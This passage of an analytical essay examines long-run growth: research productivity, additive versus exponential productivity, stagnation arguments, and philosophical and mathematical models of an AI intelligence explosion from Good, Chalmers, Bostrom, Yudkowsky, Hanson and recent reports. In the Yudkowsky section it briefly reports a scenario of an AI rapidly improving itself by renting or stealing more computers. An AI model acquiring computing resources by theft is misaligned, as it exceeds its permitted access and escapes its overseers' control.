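The steady path requires technology to improve tenfold in 200 years. If r is one third, research effort must rise by a factor of ten cubed, or 1,000, over that time. This is growth of 3.5% a year, or a doubling every 20 years.

Research has grown at about that pace before. Employment in research grew by 3.4% a year in the United States between 1981 and 2003, and by 4.1% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those rates fell to 2.1% and 2.8% between 2003 and 2018. When Jones adds China and Russia to the OECD countries, growth slows only from 3.2% to 3.0%. But he is unsure how much Chinese research has pushed the frontier forward rather than helped China catch up.

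No human population could sustain this growth for two centuries, because the number of researchers would have to rise about a thousandfold. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers now, one or two for every thousand people. A thousand times as many would be about 10 billion, roughly the whole human population at the peak that the United Nations projects for the 2080s. Everyone would have to do research, including infants and farmers.

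The results below use the same equation with slower growth in research, with λ at 1, β at 3 and technology initially growing at the steady path's rate of 1.16% a year.

| Research effort | Technology after 200 years (today = 1) | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.5% a year | 10 | 1.16% |
| Grows 1% a year | 2.8 | 0.37% |
| Stays constant | 2.0 | 0.15% |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.6 | 0.04% |

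With a constant number of researchers, technology improves in two centuries by as much as the steady path delivers in 60 years.

The last row may be closer to the demographic future than it seems. A population replaces itself when women have slightly more than two children on average. In 2015–2020 the average was 1.3 in Italy and Spain, 1.4 in Japan, 1.7 in China and 1.8 in the United States. Jones shows that if research effort shrinks at a constant rate, technology never passes a fixed ceiling, which in the table's last row is about 65% above today's level. In this outcome, which he calls "Empty Planet" after a book on falling birth rates, living standards stop rising while the population dwindles away. A more favorable β would not remove the ceiling, because even if ideas were not getting harder to find, a shrinking number of researchers would add less each year, and the additions would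 sum to a finite total.

Schooling can raise a person's productivity only so far, because each extra year adds about 5% and nobody can stay in school forever. This limits how much better researchers might make up for having fewer of them. For researchers' quality to grow exponentially, children whose parents had learned twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for that.

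A larger potential source of growth is people who could do research but never get the chance. As China, India and other countries grow richer, Jones can imagine the number of researchers worldwide growing by a factor of three or even seven. With r at one third, this would eventually raise incomes by 44% to 91%, and if half of that gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 of a percentage point to annual growth. Women made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016, and Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add as much as 0.3 of a point a year for a century. With another 0.3 from population growth, the high ends of these estimates total 1.0% a year, not far below the steady path. But this total assumes that population keeps growing by 1% a year, and it would sustain the steady path for only the first of its two centuries.

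All of this depends on r. Jones suspects that official figures undercount research because they usually leave out the effort of starting a new kind of firm. If true effort has grown more slowly than measured effort, r is higher than one third. At r = 1/2, research effort has to grow a hundredfold, or 2.3% a year, for technology to grow tenfold. At r = 1, effort has to grow only as fast as technology. Even then, a shrinking research workforce could not sustain steady growth.

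### Equal steps instead of equal percentages

All of these calculations assume that technology has grown exponentially. The New York University economist Thomas Philippon disputes this in *Additive Growth* (2022), arguing that productivity rises by the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If US total factor productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at the beginning, but the growth rate falls as productivity rises.

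He tested the idea by fitting a straight line and an exponential to productivity from 1947 to 1983 and using each to forecast 1984–2019. The two fit the first period about equally well. After 1983, the line stayed close to actual productivity, while the exponential rose far above it. In data for 23 countries going back to 1890, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than those of the additive model.

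*Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones of Stanford, with López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tests this more formally. It starts with a strong presumption in 1890 that growth is exponential, then updates it each year according to how well the exponential and additive models had forecast productivity ten years ahead. Until 1960 the US data did not clearly favour either model, but by 2022 the probability of the additive model was close to one. Professional forecasters also seem to expect roughly linear growth. When Jones and colleagues converted forecasts of labour productivity into forecasts of total factor productivity, the additive model matched them far better, except for some optimistic White House forecasts between 2017 and 2021.

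If productivity keeps following this line, steady exponential growth would not continue, even without a shortage of researchers. US productivity in 2026 would be about 2.9 on Philippon's scale, growing by 0.8% a year. After another 200 years it would be 2.7 times today's level instead of ten times, and a tenfold rise would take more than a thousand years. Incomes would grow faster than productivity, because better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment. Output per hour would rise about fourfold over the two centuries. Its annual gain in dollars would keep getting larger, while its percentage growth rate would drift towards zero.

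The straight line has steepened several times, though. Philippon finds breaks in British growth between 1650 and 1700 and again around 1830, and one in American productivity around 1930, after factories had widely adopted electricity. In the estimates of Jones and colleagues, the yearly increase more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950. Over a long enough period, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the one before, looks much like an exponential. If another break of that size came now, productivity growth would jump from 0.8% to almost 3% a year. The additive model cannot predict when a break will come, so its forecasts hold only if none occurs.

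A commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* summarises a statistical critique that exponentials fit longer periods better in a fair comparison, and that the additive (linear) model's recent advantage comes mostly from how each model treats random errors. The 2026 study's US result addresses part of this critique, since it holds under several changes to the way the trend can shift. But the study's claims have narrowed. The February version reported strong evidence across countries and periods, while the abstract of the later working paper by Jones and colleagues reports strong evidence for the United States and describes productivity in other countries as only "consistent with" the additive model. The finding is still solid for the frontier economy since the Second World War, where the case for steady growth most needs support.

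The additive view has also contributed to a dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find. According to the OECD, critics question whether constant research effort should be expected to produce a constant percentage gain. A short comment on Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* page accepts that discovery gets harder by that measure but questions its use as the benchmark. Research productivity falls less when judged by the absolute size of the yearly gain, but it still falls. The yearly gain has grown about three and a half times since the 1920s and research effort 23 times since 1930, so each unit of research now adds roughly a sixth of what it did.

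This is also a problem for Jones and colleagues, who conclude that 1 − β is close to zero. A constant number of researchers would then add a constant amount each year, so the yearly steps should have grown as the measured number of researchers grew after 1950, but they did not. Either β is well above 1, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, or the counts of researchers are badly wrong. Jones and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovative activity.

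### The case for stagnation

The economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen reached a similarly gloomy forecast by looking at what people invented instead of fitting curves. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon argues that the great inventions of the century after 1870 could happen only once, such as bringing running water, electric light and central heating into homes. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet and has hardly become faster since. He adds several "headwinds" that hold incomes back regardless of new inventions, including an ageing population, years of schooling that have stopped increasing, rising inequality and government debt.

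Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) compares American history to picking low-hanging fruit. The country had free land, many bright children who had never been to school and a stock of scientific breakthroughs that were easy to turn into products. By the 1970s it had used up most of all three. Cowen does not think the stagnation is permanent, and he predicts in the subtitle that America will "(eventually) feel better".

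Magnus Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* draws on both books and adds a physical argument. Electric motors and pumps already turn about 90% of their energy into useful work, so nobody can make them twice as efficient. The best solar panels exceed 40% efficiency. Many technologies that drove past growth are therefore close to their physical limits.

The headwinds are the strongest part of this case, because the growth accounting above supports two of them. Schooling has levelled off and the population is ageing, and neither depends on a guess about future inventions. The claim that the best inventions are behind us is much weaker, since an observer in 1870 could have said the same about the steam engine and the railway. Motors can only get so efficient, but most of what people value in a modern hospital or telephone did not come from making an older machine more efficient.

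Predictions that a particular technology will stop advancing quickly have also often been wrong. Vinding noted that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew very fast from 2012 to 2018 but apparently not after that. That computing power has since grown by several orders of magnitude. But one fast-growing technology does not refute Gordon's argument, since decades of rapid progress in chips did not speed up economic growth.

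Philippon instead argues that the slowdown Gordon and Cowen set out to explain never happened. In his account, productivity kept rising by the same amount each year after 1970, which looked like a slowdown to economists who expected constant percentage growth. Even if he is right, the percentage growth rate will keep falling, as it would if inventions were running out. His productivity series also counts the benefits of longer schooling as technology. In an alternative series that excludes them, the yearly gains themselves have shrunk somewhat.

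### From 150 years to the next 200

The American record counts against a simple version of the Singularity, in which better research tools are enough to make growth explode. Throughout this period, people have used new technology, from the typewriter to the search engine, to do research faster. Across the whole economy, this feedback has never been strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of discovery. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain why AI will be different. The usual explanation is that AI could replace researchers, while earlier tools only helped them, and nothing in the past 150 years tests that claim.

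The record is weaker evidence for two more centuries at the same pace. It covers less time than the forecast, and it comes from one country, which economists study partly because its growth went so well. During that time, the number of researchers also multiplied, schooling nearly doubled in length, and women entered the professions. To extrapolate from it is to assume that something will replace those changes when they end. With human researchers alone and r near one third, the equation predicts a long slowdown, which is closer to Gordon's view than to steady growth.

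AI could supply the missing research effort, but there is no reason to expect effective research effort to grow by exactly the 3.5% a year that the steady path requires. If it grew by 10% a year instead, the same formula would give long-run technology growth of 3.3% a year, and at 35% a year it would give close to 12%. If AI turned out to be little use in research, growth would fall below 1%.

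## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that machines could replace researchers, instead of just helping them, comes from an argument that uses no data on growth. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Machines would then design all later machines, and Good declined to guess what principles they would devise.

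Suppose people design a machine that is more intelligent than they are. If it is also better at designing machines, it can make one better than the best people could make, and therefore better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on without end. But this argument doesn't establish how large the improvements will be. If each is much smaller than the last, the total improvement can stay small even if the sequence never ends.

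### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose a premise to reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

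1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a war, an energy shortage or a ban, that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, because people or the machines themselves may not want to build the next generation.

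Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a physical machine, so a detailed enough simulation should behave as it does. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. That forecast now looks very cautious.

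The second premise needs only a modest improvement on human-level AI. Whether that improvement comes depends on how people build the first human-level system. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot produce geniuses by getting better at having children. Copying a brain has a similar limit, since a more exact copy would not be cleverer than the original. But programmers can nearly always improve a program. If AI comes from machine learning, engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

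The third premise involves a much larger increase in intelligence, from slightly above the best human to as far above humans as humans are above mice. To support it, Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis.

### What a proportional gain implies

If each system were 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, 49 generations would be enough to reach superintelligence, defined here as 100 times human intelligence. But if the gains halved with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

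How fast this happens depends on both the proportional gains and the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. In the table, the first generation takes a year.

| Gain per generation | Generation time | Time to reach 100 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | Shrinks by 9% each time | 11 years |
| Always 10% | Stays at one year | 49 years |
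| Always 10% | Grows by 10% each time | about 1,060 years |
| Halves each time | Any | Never |

The first three rows all satisfy the proportionality thesis, but the percentage growth rate of intelligence increases only in the first, where infinitely many generations would fit into 11 years. Intelligence grows exponentially in the second row, and its growth rate keeps falling in the third.

Chalmers uses a separate idea, the "speed explosion", to argue that each generation of AI would take less time than the last. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described this idea in 1985. If AI systems design computer chips, and each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of their own working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The second takes one year, because the designers now run twice as fast, and the third takes six months. Without physical limits, speed would become infinite after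 four years.

The argument has a weak conclusion and a strong one. The weak conclusion is that AI will surpass people, which happens in every row of the table. It requires only that human intelligence is not close to the maximum possible. The strong conclusion is that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond people. This also requires the gains to stay large through many generations and the generations to get shorter. A critic can accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) does roughly this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

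The proportionality thesis is an empirical claim about returns, like a claim about how much extra wheat a farmer gets from extra fertiliser, and it does not follow from the definition of intelligence. Chalmers's main evidence is the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Chalmers suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability explains why Turing invented a computer and an average person invented nothing important.

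Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design computers. The machines Turing designed could not design anything themselves, so they are no evidence that gains carry over from one generation of designers to the next. These objections seem decisive against the example, though not against the thesis.

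Chalmers does not claim to have proved the proportionality thesis. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*, he was disappointed that none had focused on the thesis, since the success of his argument "may turn largely" on it. He recounts a parody by a teacher who heard him speak at Berkeley. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so superteachers would train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. AI design may differ from teaching in this respect, but someone has to show that it does.

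A related objection is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. Chalmers answers that the argument works for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Better programmers could write systems that program better still, and abilities that depend on programming would improve too. This version assumes less, but it allows for an explosion in software while many other abilities lag.

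### Bostrom's formula and the computing record

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question of returns into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose an AI does all its own design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the AI gains the same amount of intelligence every year. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, then dI/dt = kI², which is the equation for singular growth with a growth exponent of 2.

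Bostrom's model uses the last of these assumptions. Thorstad reports that intelligence in the model doubles after 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold shortly before month 18, when it becomes infinite. We get the same figures if we assume that outside researchers keep up an effort that used to double the system's capability every 18 months, and that the system initially contributes as much effort as they do.

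To justify falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposes that capability doubled every 18 months while design effort stayed roughly constant, which he considers close to the historical pattern. Thorstad rejects both assumptions. Research effort on computer chips grew 18-fold over about four decades. He concludes that hardware became harder to improve, and that Bostrom's model would then not produce even exponential growth.

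That conclusion goes too far, because Bostrom measures effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. While effort grew 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip grew more than a millionfold, and so did the number added each year. The effort behind each additional transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 50,000. Each doubling took more effort, but recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense fell almost as fast as he assumed.

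Thorstad makes a stronger objection when he argues that growth in transistor counts is not the same as growth in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow super-exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

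One reply is that a steady rise in chess ratings does not by itself show that returns are poor, because equal steps on one scale can be equal percentages on another. Thorstad invites defenders to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate now comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It estimates the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The computing power used to train leading systems grew faster, about fivefold a year, so returns were less than proportional, but much better than if task length had grown only in equal steps.

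### Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares the returns on intelligence with a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. For AI, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement in a system's thinking leads to.

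If k is well below 1, each small gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, and millions of copies of a genius achieve little more than one copy would, so life continues much as before for centuries. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. If k is far above 1 and the gains come quickly, a single AI can improve itself within months or even days by rewriting its software and renting or stealing more computers.

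Yudkowsky expects a high k, mainly because of how human intelligence evolved. By his figures, the ape-like *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million to evolve into modern humans. If each advance in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second stage should have taken far longer. Brains also grew only about fourfold over this period, so the gain in intelligence did not require exponentially larger brains.

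He finds further evidence in the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation allowed the brain to do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking had little value, natural selection would have favoured a smaller brain that used less energy. Human ancestors developed larger brains instead, so extra thinking must have kept improving their chances of leaving descendants.

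Natural selection acted on these brains from outside, and its methods did not improve as the brains did. But an AI that redesigns itself becomes a better designer as it goes. Yudkowsky therefore expects that where evolution made steady progress, an AI facing the same difficulties would improve explosively.

The fossil record, though, doesn't show how strongly selection acted on the brain at each stage. Yudkowsky accepts that competition among early humans probably came to depend more on intelligence, which would have concentrated selection on the brain. This stronger selection in the later stage could hide falling returns. He answers that returns on single mutations cannot have fallen very low, because a mutation with a small advantage usually disappears by chance. Even one that raises fitness by 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading through the population.

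This evidence counts against a steep rise in difficulty anywhere between apes and humans. It is weaker evidence about what happens above the human level, and it measures reproductive success rather than success at designing minds. Being slightly cleverer than one's rivals can bring a large reproductive advantage, but it may not make the next improvement in AI any easier to find.

Yudkowsky imagined an intelligence explosion in which an AI on its way to superintelligence would work out how to predict the shapes of proteins, then use that knowledge to build molecular machines. AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020, but it lacked general intelligence and did not set off an explosion.

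### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad considers an intelligence explosion an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. That standard is fair for the strong conclusion, and neither Turing nor the fossil record meets it. Yudkowsky replies to such doubts that the alternatives also rest on claims about returns, which nobody has defended at comparable length. His reply supports uncertainty about the outcome but doesn't show that an explosion is likely.

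Thorstad bases a more specific objection on the falling research productivity described in the previous section. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first and nobody puts them back. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI would not bring back the easy discoveries, because the difficulty lies in the problems and not in the researchers.

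Defenders can accept all of this, and many of their models already include it. Better AI can mean more and better AI researchers, whereas discoveries by human researchers do not produce more human researchers. The outcome depends on whether research capacity grows faster than problems become harder. Thorstad replies that even slightly diminishing returns add up over many rounds of self-improvement. He allows that diminishing returns may not prevent AI from getting a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, so this objection counts against the strong conclusion much more than the weak one.

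Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If 90% of a program's running time is eliminated but the rest cannot be shortened, the program becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. Yudkowsky expects an AI to avoid such delays at first by improving its software and using existing computers. If it can reinvest its gains, improvements of 0.1% every hour would compound to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than a single hundredfold improvement that takes the same time. This argument works only while software still has room to improve. Thorstad points out that people have been working on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, and neither he nor Yudkowsky can show how much room is left.

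Thorstad's remaining objection is that physics limits every form of growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they are difficult to cool, and a factory that makes them costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that limits exist but sees little reason to think the human brain is near them. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while processors carry out billions of steps a second. An explosion could therefore start and go well past the human level before physical limits end it.

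### Single minds or whole economies

All of these arguments treat intelligence as the main thing that holds technology back. Magnus Vinding disputes this by distinguishing two meanings of "intelligence", an individual's cognitive abilities and the ability to achieve goals in general. Landing on the Moon required intelligence in the second sense, which included factories, fuel, instruments and the knowledge of thousands of people.

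In one of Vinding's two models, individual minds are by far the main constraint on progress, so growth explodes once machines surpass them. In the other, which he prefers, they are one constraint among many. People 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and some groups had larger ones. Since then, mostly tools and culture have changed. Computers have far surpassed people at arithmetic and memory for decades, and scientists use them everywhere, but average world economic growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to around 3% in the 2010s. Vinding therefore expects growth to stay close to recent trends even if AI surpasses people at most mental tasks.

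Yudkowsky interprets the same history differently. People had to improve their tools because they could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so the past does not show what would happen if they could. Until recently, computers also did only part of the work of research, and people had to do the rest. Vinding's evidence shows that automating part of research need not speed up growth, but not what automating all of it would do. Vinding's point about factories and energy still applies, however clever the machines become.

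Hanson also thinks capability lies in the economy as a whole, but he expects growth to accelerate. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI could rapidly improve itself and leave everyone else behind, a scenario they called "foom". They debated it again in person in 2011. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that describes the story he doubts. In that story, a small team with resources that are tiny by world standards finds one big innovation in software architecture, and its AI quickly becomes extremely powerful.

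Hanson objects that innovation rarely works this way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says most innovation consists of many small improvements, with an occasional larger one. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes his complaint that a sudden local explosion would need "quite unusual lumpiness" compared with the history of tools, computers and AI. If useful ideas are small and spread quickly, no project can get far ahead.

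Yudkowsky again uses human evolution as a counterexample. Countries stay fairly close to one another because knowledge crosses borders, and poor countries can grow quickly by borrowing it. Chimpanzees could not borrow the genes that improved human brains, so they fell further behind. An AI project whose methods are secret, or do not work in other systems, could leave its competitors behind in the same way. He also thinks Hanson pays too much attention to the number of minds and too little to their quality, since no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human scientist.

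Hanson distrusts such arguments because they use new abstractions that nobody has tested on familiar cases. He prefers to extrapolate from earlier changes in growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky replies that people who reason this way choose different precedents and get different answers. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* similarly questions what rule of inference allows Hanson to extend his trend to AI. This is a serious weakness in his forecast because there have been so few earlier transitions.

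Events since 2008 have favoured Hanson's view that no single project would pull far ahead. Several companies have built leading AI systems with similar methods and have stayed fairly close to one another. But his view gives little support to those who expect steady growth. In his scenario, software copies of human brains replace human workers, and the world economy doubles every month to every year. Even the slow end would be growth of 100% a year, with no single AI in the lead.

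## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

The equation that explains steady growth can also produce explosive growth if AI does the research, because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers.

### From human researchers to software

In the equation for new ideas, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), L is research effort, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research it can do with a given amount of computing power. If AI systems can do everything that human researchers do, total research effort is computing power, C, times efficiency:

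L = C × A

Substituting this for L gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p from the first section, with p = 1 + λ − β. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δC^λ A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises.

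With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β. If AI does the research, p rises by λ because every improvement also enlarges the workforce. But automating research does not guarantee an explosion. If AI software had the values that Bloom and colleagues found for the whole US economy, with λ at 1 and β at 3, each doubling of efficiency would take four times as long as the one before. If β were instead 0.2, their value for computer chips, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before.

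Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two systems. The table shows two ways this could continue.

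| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 … | 2, 3, 4.5 … | 0.63 |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 … | 2, 1.5, 1.1 … | 1.71 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the explosion, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. The doubling times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency would become infinite. The model holds hardware fixed because new chips and data centres take years to build, while a company can use better software almost immediately.

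Software can improve quickly even when each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves 32-fold in ten months. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next two take 19 and 12 days, and the equation reaches infinity in under three months.

Steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Forethought suggests that growth might still be steady if people restricted AI research whenever progress seemed too fast and lifted the restrictions whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and relaxed lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. These political decisions would keep growth steady, though probably at a rate far above 1.16% a year.

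### Seventeen months to a tenfold acceleration

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used averages from historical data on three areas of AI research in the equation. The group includes the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The averages were 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39 and p is also 1.39.

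Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality must double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double training efficiency.

| Doublings so far | Month | Software quality (start = 1) | Pace of progress (start = 1) | Months to the next doubling |
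|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 32 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 16.1 | 128 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 512 | 11.4 | 0.4 |

After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the equation reaches infinity less than two months later, at month 19. Chan and colleagues regard that infinity as the point where the equation breaks down, not as something that could happen.

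The calculation makes strong assumptions. It assumes that AI does all the research and that doubling software quality is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. It keeps the returns r at 1.39 through at least nine doublings, although they must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. It holds computing power fixed and assumes that shortages of computing power or data never hold research back. It also sets no minimum time for any step, even though training a leading system can take three months or more. Economists have mostly tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year.

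The λ of 1.40 is also surprising, because duplicated work should keep it at or below 1. It means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as many discoveries. Capping λ at 1 and keeping r at 1.39 changes the timing more than the conclusion, since the tenfold acceleration still happens but takes 23 months instead of 17.

The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a researcher's day of work corresponds to about 500,000. If AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies now employ thousands, so this increase in research effort should shorten the first doubling considerably.

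The largest uncertainty is the value of r. For one of the three research areas, the 90% range runs from 0.73 to 2.09. At the low end, each doubling would take 21% longer than the last, and software would improve eightfold in 17 months instead of about 400-fold. Li and colleagues turned this range into an illustrative probability distribution, in which r has a 74% chance of exceeding 1. When r exceeds 1, the median time to infinity is 17 months, but 15% of cases take more than five years and 7% take more than ten.

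Chance would make the date uncertain even if we knew r exactly. If progress comes as separate breakthroughs that arrive at random and each double software quality, then with r at 1.39 the average wait is 19 months, but the 90% range is about 10 to 32 months.

### Which equations reach infinity

These models all use a power of A, and any power above 1 gives singular growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what happens with other equations. Suppose technology grows at the rate dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes:

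t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If A grows at the rate f(A), growth is singular if the integral of 1/f(A) from A's starting value to infinity is finite. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, the integral is infinite and growth is exponential.

Other functions, like Sandberg's example in the first section, make A grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. If f(A) = A log A, the solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three. This could happen if each AI researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, because they learned a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil preferred this kind of equation for the same reason, and because he doubted that a finite world could contain infinite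 knowledge.

Continuous equations rarely produce growth that is faster than exponential but not singular. The equation dA/dt = A log A does, but A log A grows more slowly than A raised to any power above 1, so a small change to the equation can make the growth singular or merely exponential. Ord argues that this intermediate growth becomes the normal case once we account for the time research takes.

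### Generation time

An AI system has to design its successor, run experiments and train it before the successor can start work, so progress comes in steps. If Aₙ is the level of AI capability after n steps, then Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ), where f(Aₙ) is the gain from the next step. However fast f grows, A is finite after any finite number of steps. If every step takes three months, only four fit into a year, so A can't become infinite by any particular date.

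To reach infinity, infinitely many steps must fit into a finite time. Ord proves that growth in such a stepwise model is singular if and only if it meets two conditions:

- *The Zeno condition.* The generation times add up to a finite total.
- *The boundlessness condition.* The gains add up to infinity.

The Zeno condition requires more than generation times that approach zero. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total is infinite, so growth is never singular, even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. But if the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and A becomes infinite by then even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to it. Whether growth is singular therefore depends far more on how quickly the generations shorten than on how much each one achieves.

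Solomonoff's speed explosion in chip design meets the Zeno condition because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that chip speeds need not grow exponentially to meet it. Infinitely many generations of machines fit into 3.3 years if the nth is n² times as fast as the first, but they take infinitely long if it is only n times as fast.

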